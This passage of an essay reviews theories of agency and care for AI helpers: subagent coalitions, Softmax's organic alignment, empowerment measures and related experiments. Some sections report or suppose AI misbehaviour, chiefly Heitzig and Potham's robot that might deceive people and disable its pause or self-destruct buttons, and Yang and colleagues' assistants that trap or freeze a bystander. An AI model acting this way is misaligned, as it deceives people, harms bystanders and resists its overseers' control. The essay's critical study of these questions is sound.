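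The auction needs someone to decide how much reward a result deserves. Subagents may disagree about that, and no later observation will show which of them was right. Ngo therefore suggests a random-ballot vote, in which each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. This follows Toby Newberry and Toby Ord's proposal for a kind of moral parliament. Because its result is partly random, the vote avoids Arrow's theorem, which concerns non-random rules for combining several people's rankings into one.

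Suppose a parent has two equal factions, one that wants to work all weekend and one that wants to spend it with the children. The first gets 10 from a weekend of work and 0 from a weekend with the children, and the second gets the reverse. One day of each is worth 7 to both.

| How they vote | Work faction expects | Family faction expects |
|---|---|---|
| Each votes for its favourite | 5 | 5 |
| Both vote for one day of each | 7 | 7 |
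| Only the family faction votes for one day of each | 8.5 | 3.5 |

Both do better by moving to the compromise, and Ngo expects subagents to strike such deals. Pairs that had reached a deal could then bargain with other pairs to form larger coalitions. A small faction can bargain too. If the work faction had 80 per cent of the votes, it would expect 8 without a deal and refuse to move all its votes to the compromise. But if each faction moved 20 per cent of the total vote, the work faction's expected score would rise from 8 to 8.8 and the family faction's from 2 to 2.8.

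These deals are fragile, however, because the factions are in a prisoner's dilemma. In the table, the work faction gets 8.5 instead of 7 by breaking the agreement if the family faction keeps it, and 5 instead of 3.5 if the family faction breaks it too. People vote honestly under a random ballot because voting for their favourite is always best for them, but this also gives them a reason to break any promise to vote for something else. A compromise therefore requires enforcement, or enough future votes to make a reputation for keeping promises worth having.

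Ngo himself notes that bargaining encourages threats. The work faction could announce that its favourite option is now a month abroad, worth 9 to itself and −10 to the family faction. Without a deal, the family faction would then expect a value of 0, so it might accept a weekend of work with breakfast together, even if that plan was worth only 1 to it.

Ngo's proposed use of the votes raises another difficulty. The votes produce a probability distribution, and he suggests judging a plan by how far its results diverge from that distribution. A preference prior works the same way, so a vote of nine to one for feeding the baby could again favour feeding her only nine nights in ten.

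A commenter suggested using a second market for values. Suppose being fed and not being fed are equally likely, with utilities of 6 and 2. Multiplying each probability by its utility and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives 0.75 and 0.25, which the commenter calls "shouldness". Dividing these by the original probabilities gives 1.5 and 0.5, which have the same ratio as the utilities. Subagents could trade on shouldness in the same way as on probabilities. But nothing in the world settles a bet about what should happen, and the commenter admits that the coalition's own eventual view would have to settle it.

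### Whether the two routes meet

Ngo's main hypothesis is that his two routes converge. He thinks utility maximisers bargaining over decision procedures would often choose something like his modified active inference agent. The group would then have beliefs (the market's prices) and goals (the result of the vote), as its members do. This would largely satisfy Kulveit's demand that wholes and parts be the same kind of thing.

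Ngo finds support in Andrew Critch's work on negotiable reinforcement learning, which implies that agents who disagree about the future should bet their influence on it. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 0.8 chance of rain tomorrow and Bob thinks 0.2. They could split ten cakes equally, or Alice could get all of them if it rains and Bob all of them if it doesn't. Each expects eight cakes from the bet, so both prefer it to five. Once the weather is known, each person's weight in Harsanyi's weighted sum is multiplied by the probability they had given to that weather. If they started with equal weights and it rains, Alice's weight becomes four times Bob's.

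This is reasonable evidence that bargainers would invent something like a prediction market, but it doesn't show that they would also choose the auction or the vote. It is also troubling if we hope such a group would be kind. If Alice and Bob have the same disagreement on five days and it rains every time, Alice's weight becomes 1,024 times Bob's. In a weighted sum, the same number determines both how much say Bob has and how much his welfare counts, so a family run this way would soon ignore what was good for its youngest child if she was bad at predicting.

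### Whether a coalition would last

One critic of Ngo's theory expects coalitions to collapse into ordinary expected utility maximisers, because the subagents could choose a leader at random. Ngo replied that this would be very inefficient. He is right if each extra cake is worth less than the last, but when utility is linear, as in his own cake example, Alice and Bob lose nothing on average by choosing a leader this way.

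Ngo also compared coalitions to democracies. He granted that countries often become dictatorships, but thought that these countries tend to fall behind the rest. Another commenter expected democracies to lose this advantage once machines could do most people's jobs, which is close to Kulveit's fear about institutions that no longer need people.

The critic's other examples come from biology. One is the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of small specialised organisms that can't survive alone, but which looks and acts like a single jellyfish from a distance. The critic thinks that when subagents cooperate this well, they become parts of a machine, and we can predict the whole without mentioning them. This is a good argument about prediction, but if things can go well or badly for the subagents, we have a reason to pay attention to them even when that doesn't help us predict anything.

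The critic also pointed out that simple chess programs have clear goals and no subagents. Ngo replied that his theory is about agents that have to form new concepts. The bottom of his hierarchy could consist of simple utility maximisers, such as one that gets 1 for picking up a cup within the next second and −10 for knocking it over. At higher levels, he thinks an agent benefits from having parts that don't share all their concepts. For example, one part may devise a clever plan, and another may know from experience that such plans usually fail, even if it can't find the flaw. He accepts that coalitions and ideal utility maximisers would act alike if both were good enough at planning.

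The critic later became less confident in the standard theory but still wasn't persuaded by Ngo's. A more practical objection, raised in the discussion of *Scott Garrabrant rejects the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives axiom*, is that organisations often decay when too many departments have a say in every decision, and coalitional agency seems to encourage this. Another objection there is that Ngo doesn't explain what a goal is. He calls his work vague and tentative and agrees that it needs much more mathematics. The market and the auction each have a formal theory, but he hasn't yet proved anything about how they would work together.

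### Listening without forming a coalition

Another commenter thought coalitions unnecessary because a single agent could choose to listen to others, meaning that it commits in advance to use someone's answer in a certain way, whatever the answer is. The daughter who lets her father decide about the ready meals does this. An agent that listened to the right people in the right way would act as their coalition would, without being made of them.

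This suits many cases of care better than Ngo's model does. A mother can listen to a toddler who couldn't bid in an auction, and she can give weight to the wishes of someone who has no power over her. But it leaves everything up to the listener. If the father's choice always depends on his daughter being willing to listen, he has no protection when she loses patience. Ngo's procedures are meant for people who need such protection, but they protect only those who can take part.

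### Softmax and organic alignment

Softmax, a San Francisco company, hopes to study how parts relate to wholes by experiment. Core Memory's *Emmett Shear Is Back With Softmax* describes it as a ten-person start-up founded by Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin. According to Softmax's *Align to flourish*, "organic alignment" occurs when individuals depend on one another and come to share the goal that their group should flourish. Softmax compares this to the body, where liver and muscle cells do different things from day to day but share a deeper goal. The "we" of the cells becomes an "I" whose goals aren't a simple sum of the cells' goals.

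Softmax contrasts this with control, which it calls hierarchical alignment. It argues that rules or orders work only until they are wrong, and that a cleverer subordinate is more likely to be right when its superior is wrong. The company trains groups of simple agents together in game-like worlds. If small groups learn to act as one, it plans to let those groups form larger ones, and eventually to include people.

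Softmax has so far published more ideas than results. Its *Essays and research* page lists essays up to October 2026 but no experimental paper. Its *Media* page includes a technical talk from July 2025 about using this kind of training to evolve cooperation, and its website now offers leagues of multiplayer games for people and their coding programs. A published experiment would need to show more than cooperation, since selfish agents also cooperate when they can see that it will benefit them.

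In *Red Button, Blue Button*, an essay for Softmax, Agarwal (2026) discusses a poll in which everyone presses a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone lives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red live. Language models that answered quickly often chose blue, and those that reasoned at length more often chose red. Agarwal doesn't consider this conclusive, because small changes in wording can change the answers.

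The usual argument for red is that it always keeps you alive, while your vote almost never changes the result. Agarwal thinks this reasoning holds even for someone who values other people's lives above her own, apart from a small chance of a tie. But that small chance can be enough to justify pressing blue. Suppose there are 101 people, and one of them thinks that every number of blue votes among the other 100, from 0 to 100, is equally likely. There is a 1/101 chance that exactly 50 of the others press blue, in which case her blue vote saves all 50, so on average it saves 50/101 of a life. If fewer than 50 do, pressing blue kills her, and the chance of that is also 50/101. With these beliefs, anyone who values other lives even slightly more than her own should press blue.

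Agarwal proposes training AI systems in settings where success depends on reasoning well about others and sustaining cooperation. Agarwal concedes that groups in nature and history have a mixed record, including cancer, slavery and factory farming, and that AI systems trained together might also learn deception faster.

Critics of organic alignment worry about what a group may do to its members. One wrote that the same process has produced leaders like Stalin and Mao, and that AI systems aligned this way might come to see humans as parasites instead of useful parts. A cult also seems to fit Softmax's definition, since its members depend on one another and want the group to flourish. To rule out cults as unhealthy, Softmax would need a standard of health that includes how the members are doing.

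A reply on Softmax's behalf partly did this, describing the aim as an agent that cares about the survival of the larger whole and of its parts, including itself. But the body is an awkward model for that aim. It stays healthy partly by killing cells that are damaged or no longer needed, and nobody thinks this is unkind, because nothing matters to a cell. Things do matter to the members of a family, so parents who treated a sick child this way would be monstrous, even if the rest of the family benefited.

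## Valuing what another agent is able to do

Unlike cells, people have plans. A helper who thinks only about what is good for them may leave them less able to carry out those plans, so some researchers propose that a helper should value a person's agency itself. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) follows Gopnik in holding that a good caregiver supports another person's developing agency instead of steering them towards a fixed outcome. Formalizing this requires a measure of what someone is able to do.

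### Counting the states someone can reach

The usual measure is empowerment, which Wilson and colleagues used to grade an agent in a maze. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed it in 2005. It is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about the state it ends up in:

empowerment = maximum, over ways of choosing actions, of *H*(later state) − *H*(later state given the actions)

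The first entropy is large when the agent could end up in many different states, and the second is large when chance decides the result, whatever the agent does. If each action always has the same result, the second entropy is zero, and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. A woman who can walk to any of the eight rooms in her house has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. If someone locks all but two of them, she has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the lights then fail and she ends up in the wrong room one time in ten, she has about 0.53 bits. If she is equally likely to end up in either room no matter which one she heads for, her empowerment is zero.

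*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that can open four doors for someone. One door is too small for her, and two of the others lead to the same place. Opening all four gives her no more empowerment than opening the right two.

### Helping without guessing the goal

In an assistance game, the helper tries to infer what the person wants, and a wrong guess can do harm. Du and colleagues wanted a robot that could help without guessing. They simulated a person on a small grid who was trying to reach a square unknown to the robot but was trapped by blocks too heavy for her to move. Some robots inferred her goal from her movements and moved the blocks accordingly. Another moved them to increase the number of different states her actions could lead to. These are the results of 100 trials with blocks on all four sides of her.

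| Robot | She reached her goal | Average steps when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two goals, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Guesses between two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Guesses among all the squares | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases her empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The guessing robots failed when they pushed a block onto the goal. The person then stood beside the block, which gave the robot no further clues, and both waited until time ran out. The empowerment robot avoided this but was slower. When the robot could narrow the possibilities to two, including the right one, guessing worked better.

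Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft between two flags, with the help of a program that could override their controls but couldn't see the flags. Each person made 50 attempts with each of two versions of the program. They landed 17 per cent of the time with a version trained only on the results of the game, and 33 per cent with one that also received a bonus for empowerment. As a rough proxy for empowerment, the program simulated ten random flights from the craft's current position and measured how much their end points varied.

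The second version slowed and steadied the craft, and people found the task easier with it. They also reported somewhat more control, but that difference could have been due to chance. When Du and colleagues gave the bonus too much weight, the program overrode the pilot and hovered, which they attribute to an excessive preference for stability. One might also expect a helper that values options to hover, since landing removes those options.

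*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models. It treats such methods as a special case of assistance games, with empowerment standing in for the person's unknown goals. This claim is reasonable, and more modest than the claim that empowerment is what a carer should want for someone.

### Options that nobody wants

Suppose the woman with eight rooms only ever wants to be in her study. If someone locks six of the other rooms, her empowerment falls by 2 bits, even though she loses nothing she wanted. Locking only the study does harm her, but it lowers her empowerment by just 0.19 bits, about a tenth as much, because she can still reach the other seven rooms.

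A helper who had no idea which room she wanted would be right to rank the changes this way, because her favourite room would have a one-in-four chance of still being open after the first and a seven-in-eight chance after the second. So the measure makes sense for strangers. But caring about someone usually involves finding out what they want, and a friend who knew she wanted the study wouldn't need the calculation.

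She might still mind the six locked doors. Her tastes could change, or she might dislike being shut in even if she never meant to leave. These are reasons to give some weight to the options people have, but a utility function can include those options as one good among others.

Empowerment also ignores whether the states are worth reaching. A person who can reach any of eight rooms in the next minute has 3 bits of empowerment over that minute, even if all eight are on fire. Measuring over a longer period helps, because a dead person can't affect anything and so has zero empowerment. A longer period also explains why a parent holds a toddler's hand beside a busy road, which limits what the child can do now but makes her more likely to be able to act later. But the choice of period then settles many of the questions a carer faces, such as how much freedom a teenager should give up now for a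 better career.

Promises raise another problem. Suppose a man could spend Saturday in eight ways, and he promises his daughter that he will come to her play. If the promise binds him, his empowerment falls from 3 bits to zero. A helper who wanted to maximise his empowerment would have talked him out of promising. Keeping the promise might gain him options in the long run, since people offer more to those who keep their word. But he may just want his daughter to be able to count on him, and she can't if he keeps his options open.

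The hardest case may be a nurse looking after a man who has a few hours to live. She can do almost nothing to increase his influence over the future. She can let him decide whether to have the window open, and such choices may matter a great deal to him. But if he is too ill to choose anything, a helper who valued only his empowerment would have no reason to stay, even though relieving his pain would still matter.

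### A measure that allows for mistakes

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, start from the goals a person might have. For each possible goal, their robot estimates the probability that the person would achieve it if she had that goal. Her power, with the settings they used in their experiment, is

power = log₂ *X*, where *X* = sum over possible goals of (probability of achieving the goal)²

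Someone who could achieve any of eight goals for certain has 3 bits, as before. Squaring the probabilities favours reliability. A choice between two certain results gives an *X* of 2, or 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four different results in all, gives an *X* of 4 × 0.5² = 1, or 0 bits.

The probabilities also depend on the person's limitations. For example, a woman might be nine times as likely to pick the option she wants as any one of the others.

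| Number of options | Chance that she gets the one she wants | Empowerment if she made no mistakes | Heitzig and Potham's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 1 bit | 0.70 bits |
| 8 | 0.56 | 3 bits | 1.34 bits |
| 50 | 0.16 | 5.64 bits | 0.27 bits |

Eight options are best for her, but a robot that maximised empowerment would keep adding more. Heitzig and Potham's robot would also check its instructions. In a simple example where a fairly patient person gives the wrong order one time in ten, the robot does best to ask for confirmation twice before acting.

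In Heitzig and Potham's model, a robot's promises increase people's power because people expect the worst from the robot unless it has ruled that out. The robot therefore has a reason to label its buttons and commit to doing what the labels say, so that people can use them. This model fits the father's promise better than empowerment does, at least from his daughter's point of view.

Heitzig and Potham also had to decide how to combine several people's power. Their rule ranks the possible situations at any one time by

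−(1/*X*₁ + 1/*X*₂ + ...)

Suppose Alice and Bob can each achieve either of two goals, for a score of −1. If the robot left Bob with one goal and gave Alice eight, the score would fall to −(1 + 1/8) = −1.125. The score would stay below −1 however many goals Alice gained, so the robot would not take away Bob's last choice for her benefit. A robot that added up their bits would make this trade, because the total would rise from 2 to 3. Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities doesn't give individuals this protection either.

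In their small experiment, a simulated person stood behind a locked door, and the robot had to increase her power without knowing where she wanted to go. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way. This shows the calculation can work, but the door blocked so many possible goals that opening it was an easy choice.

Heitzig and Potham worked out most of the robot's other behaviour on paper, and some of it is troubling. The robot might give people false beliefs about one another if they would achieve more that way. If it had a pause button and a self-destruct button, it would generally disable the self-destruct button, and it might disable the pause button too if it thought itself useful enough. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase people's power overall. But a friend who lied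 to you so that you would get more done, or refused to leave because you would do worse without him, would not be respecting your agency. The measure counts what people can achieve but gives no separate weight to their right to refuse help.

### When the helper changes what people want

Many researchers want AI systems to do what people intend. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) reply that people's intentions depend partly on their surroundings, which will increasingly include those systems. The easiest way for a program to satisfy people's preferences may be to change those preferences. Mitelut and colleagues therefore argue that designers should penalise any loss of human agency separately, rather than rely on people to ask for their agency to be preserved.

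Mitelut and colleagues simulated programs that recommend actions and learn from the results. Even truthful programs that coerced nobody could magnify small random biases. A program that could affect what people valued changed their goals drastically, although its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on them. They suggest fixed limits on such influence. The simulations show that such drift is possible, but how often it happens depends on how real people respond to recommendations.

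Empowerment doesn't detect this danger. Suppose a man listens to eight kinds of music equally often, until a program that keeps recommending jazz gets him to play nothing else. He could still choose any of the eight, so his empowerment is still 3 bits. Some researchers use "effective empowerment", which is calculated from the person's actual habits instead of the best possible way of choosing. His effective empowerment falls from 3 bits to zero, but it would also be zero for a man who has loved only jazz since he was a boy. Neither measure shows whether someone came to his tastes in a way he would endorse, which is what Kulveit wanted a theory to describe in the case of the cult.

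Mitelut and colleagues also think that AI systems, rather than people, must increasingly judge whether people are losing agency. This is awkward because a person who can't overrule an AI's judgment about his agency has already lost some of it. They even think systems that chose people's goals for them might be safer, which someone who valued agency for its own sake could hardly accept.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) more narrowly tests how well AI assistants support their users' agency. In some of its tests, a simulated student asks for guidance on a problem but not for the answer, and the assistant scores well if it helps the student think the problem through. The student may then be able to solve the next one alone. Such help is closer to what parents do than unlocking doors is, because it changes the person and not only her surroundings.

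### Helping one person at another's expense

A helper who increases one person's options may reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), using an assistant, a user and a bystander on a grid of 25 squares. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal and got a new one when they reached it. The assistant could move boxes that blocked the way, and its training rewarded it only for helping the user.

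Yang and colleagues generated 100 random layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. In each layout, they compared the bystander's effective empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table shows how often the trained assistant left the bystander with less.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
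|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed the bystander even though nobody had given them a reason to. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time, and froze him whenever he tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant trying to infer the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as noise, whereas one trained on empowerment already expects him to move at random.

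They also prove a theorem about when such losses occur. Suppose the assistant takes harmful actions five more times than the random assistant does, each taking at least 0.4 bits from the bystander, and everything else it does gives him back at most 1 bit. He then loses at least 1 bit overall. The proof is little more than arithmetic, but the theorem correctly attributes the loss to the assistant's choices and not only to the layout.

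The comparison with a random assistant makes some of the results hard to interpret. In one layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant never let him out because the user did not need that corner. A random assistant would sometimes free him by accident, so the trained one counted as disempowering him, although it did him no harm compared with an assistant that did nothing. A random assistant with the power to freeze people would presumably also use it now and then, which would lower the standard of comparison and may explain part of the fall to 27 per cent.

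Yang and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of valuing the bystander's empowerment as well, adding it to the user's with equal weight. Among 106 layouts in which the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new assistant increased his empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. Yang and colleagues note that the theory does not settle how much weight each person should get, a problem that Harsanyi's theorem also left open.

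### Care that begins with staying alive

In all these proposals, a designer decides that the helper should value someone's agency. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) try to explain how an agent could come to value another's agency on its own. They start from the fact that an agent with a body is part of the world and can die.

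A dead agent has zero empowerment because it can do nothing to change its state. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that an agent trying to survive for a long time in a world it can't fully predict should therefore keep its empowerment high. Other agents affect how much it can do. The agent also has to learn where its self ends, partly by finding out what it can reliably control or predict. A partner that coordinates with it dependably may come to count as part of that self, so that helping the partner act also increases the agent's own empowerment.

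The argument has some weak steps. Staying alive is different from having many options, since a limpet can survive on a rock with very few. Reliable control is also a poor guide to whom one should care about, since a man can control his car much more reliably than his teenage son. Christov-Moore and colleagues say that coordination and prediction count too, not only control, but an agent that wanted to enlarge its self could still do so by making other people more obedient.

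Suppose two climbers are crossing a mountain range and one breaks a leg. The other climber can choose among four routes a day if she goes on alone, which gives her 2 bits. If she stays to help, she has only two routes, or 1 bit. If both were healthy, the pair could choose among sixteen routes together, or 4 bits. Assume she adds up her bits over three days.

| | Leaves him | Helps, and he recovers after a day | Helps, and he doesn't recover |
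|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Day 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Day 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 9 | 3 |

An agent who values another only for what he can do should help him if he will soon be useful again, and leave him if he won't. Christov-Moore and colleagues describe the value of others to such an agent as instrumental and only "potentially" more than that. If she cared about him for his own sake, she would have a reason to stay in both cases. She might also stay if he had become part of her self, but she could still abandon him to save her life, as a climber may cut off an arm trapped under a boulder.

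The formal part of their account is mostly a set of definitions in the language of reinforcement learning. For example, they define an agent's "integrity" as its ability to avoid states from which it can't recover. They report no experiment of their own but cite two simulations by others as support. In one, an agent seeking to keep its future as varied as possible gave up some freedom of action so that a pet could move about more. It did this only when its description of the world included the pet's position.

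In the other simulation, which bears more directly on care, two agents each had to keep their own condition stable to survive. Agents that could see their partner's condition helped only when the experimenters made that condition part of the agents' own drives. Christov-Moore and colleagues treat this as evidence that care comes from extending the self. But the result counts against the claim that mortality leads to care, because mortal agents that could see a partner in trouble didn't help until the experimenters changed their drives.

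They suggest ways to test their account in simulations where agents wear out, lose senses or suffer permanent damage. A good test would include partners who could never return an agent's help.

### The size of what an agent cares about

Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, propose comparing agents by the scope of their goals. They define stress as the gap between how things are and how they would ideally be, care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the ability to find and pursue that relief. A bacterium tries to manage the sugar around it. A dog probably can't care about something that will happen a hundred miles away in two months, but people can care about what happens after they die. Doctor and colleagues draw a "light cone" for each agent, a region of space and time that contains everything it can care about. This region can extend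 beyond what the agent can affect.

Doctor and colleagues use an example from biology to explain how care might spread to others. Some neighbouring cells are joined by channels that let signals pass directly from the inside of one to the inside of the other. Calcium released by an injury to one cell spreads to the second, which can't distinguish it from calcium released by its own injury. Each cell then protects its neighbour as it would protect itself. Doctor and colleagues say that the self has grown and that the cells are no less selfish than before. An agent could likewise use the sensors that monitor its own condition to monitor someone else's.

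Unlike the climber's reasons for helping, this kind of care doesn't depend on the other agent being useful. If the baby's hunger is itself the stress a parent wants to relieve, she has the same reason to get up whether or not the baby ever does anything for her.

The extreme case is the Bodhisattva, a Buddhist ideal figure who vows to seek awakening for the sake of all living beings, at every place and time. Doctor and colleagues conclude that anyone who sincerely takes the vow has an unlimited range of care from that moment, although their ability to act on it is as limited as before. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that what an agent cares about is what it actively spends energy on, since someone who has just taken the vow has spent energy on very few beings.

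The size of an agent's concern also doesn't show whether the agent is kind. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026), a later account of the same idea, gives the example of people working to stabilise world food prices over the next century. Someone who planned to corner the world's grain for a century would have a goal of the same size. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* makes the similar point that members of a drug cartel care about their operation as much as doctors at Médecins Sans Frontières care about theirs.

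Doctor and colleagues consider this objection in the form of Māra, a demon who wants to prevent every being from awakening. His concern is as wide as the Bodhisattva's, and he wants nothing for himself. They answer that he only wants to keep things as they are, which takes less knowledge and effort than endlessly improving them. That seems doubtful, because beings trying to awaken will keep finding new ways to do it, and he would have to understand and defeat each one. Even if Māra had a smaller light cone, his malice would be a better reason to fear him than the size of his light cone.

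Comparing two agents' light cones would also require finding out their goals, which was the problem with the tests for agency. Doctor and colleagues describe the light cone as a probability distribution over states, but a diagram of it doesn't show how an observer could estimate those probabilities from behaviour.

*Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) builds on their work with a formula for "boundless care". The formula adds other people's well-being to an active inference agent's generative model, along with a number that determines how strongly signs of their distress affect the agent. If the designer set that number high, the agent would presumably respond even to people who could do nothing for it. But the number, like Albarracin and colleagues' empathy parameter, doesn't explain where care comes from.

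An agent that treats another's distress as its own stress can also remove that stress by looking away. Some of the dictators in Dana and colleagues' experiment paid a dollar to do something similar. Doctor and colleagues define stress as a gap between states of the world, not as a feeling, so on their definition looking away does not change the gap. But an agent built from outward-facing sensors might be trying to change only its sensor readings, like the parent who would be satisfied by unplugging the baby monitor.
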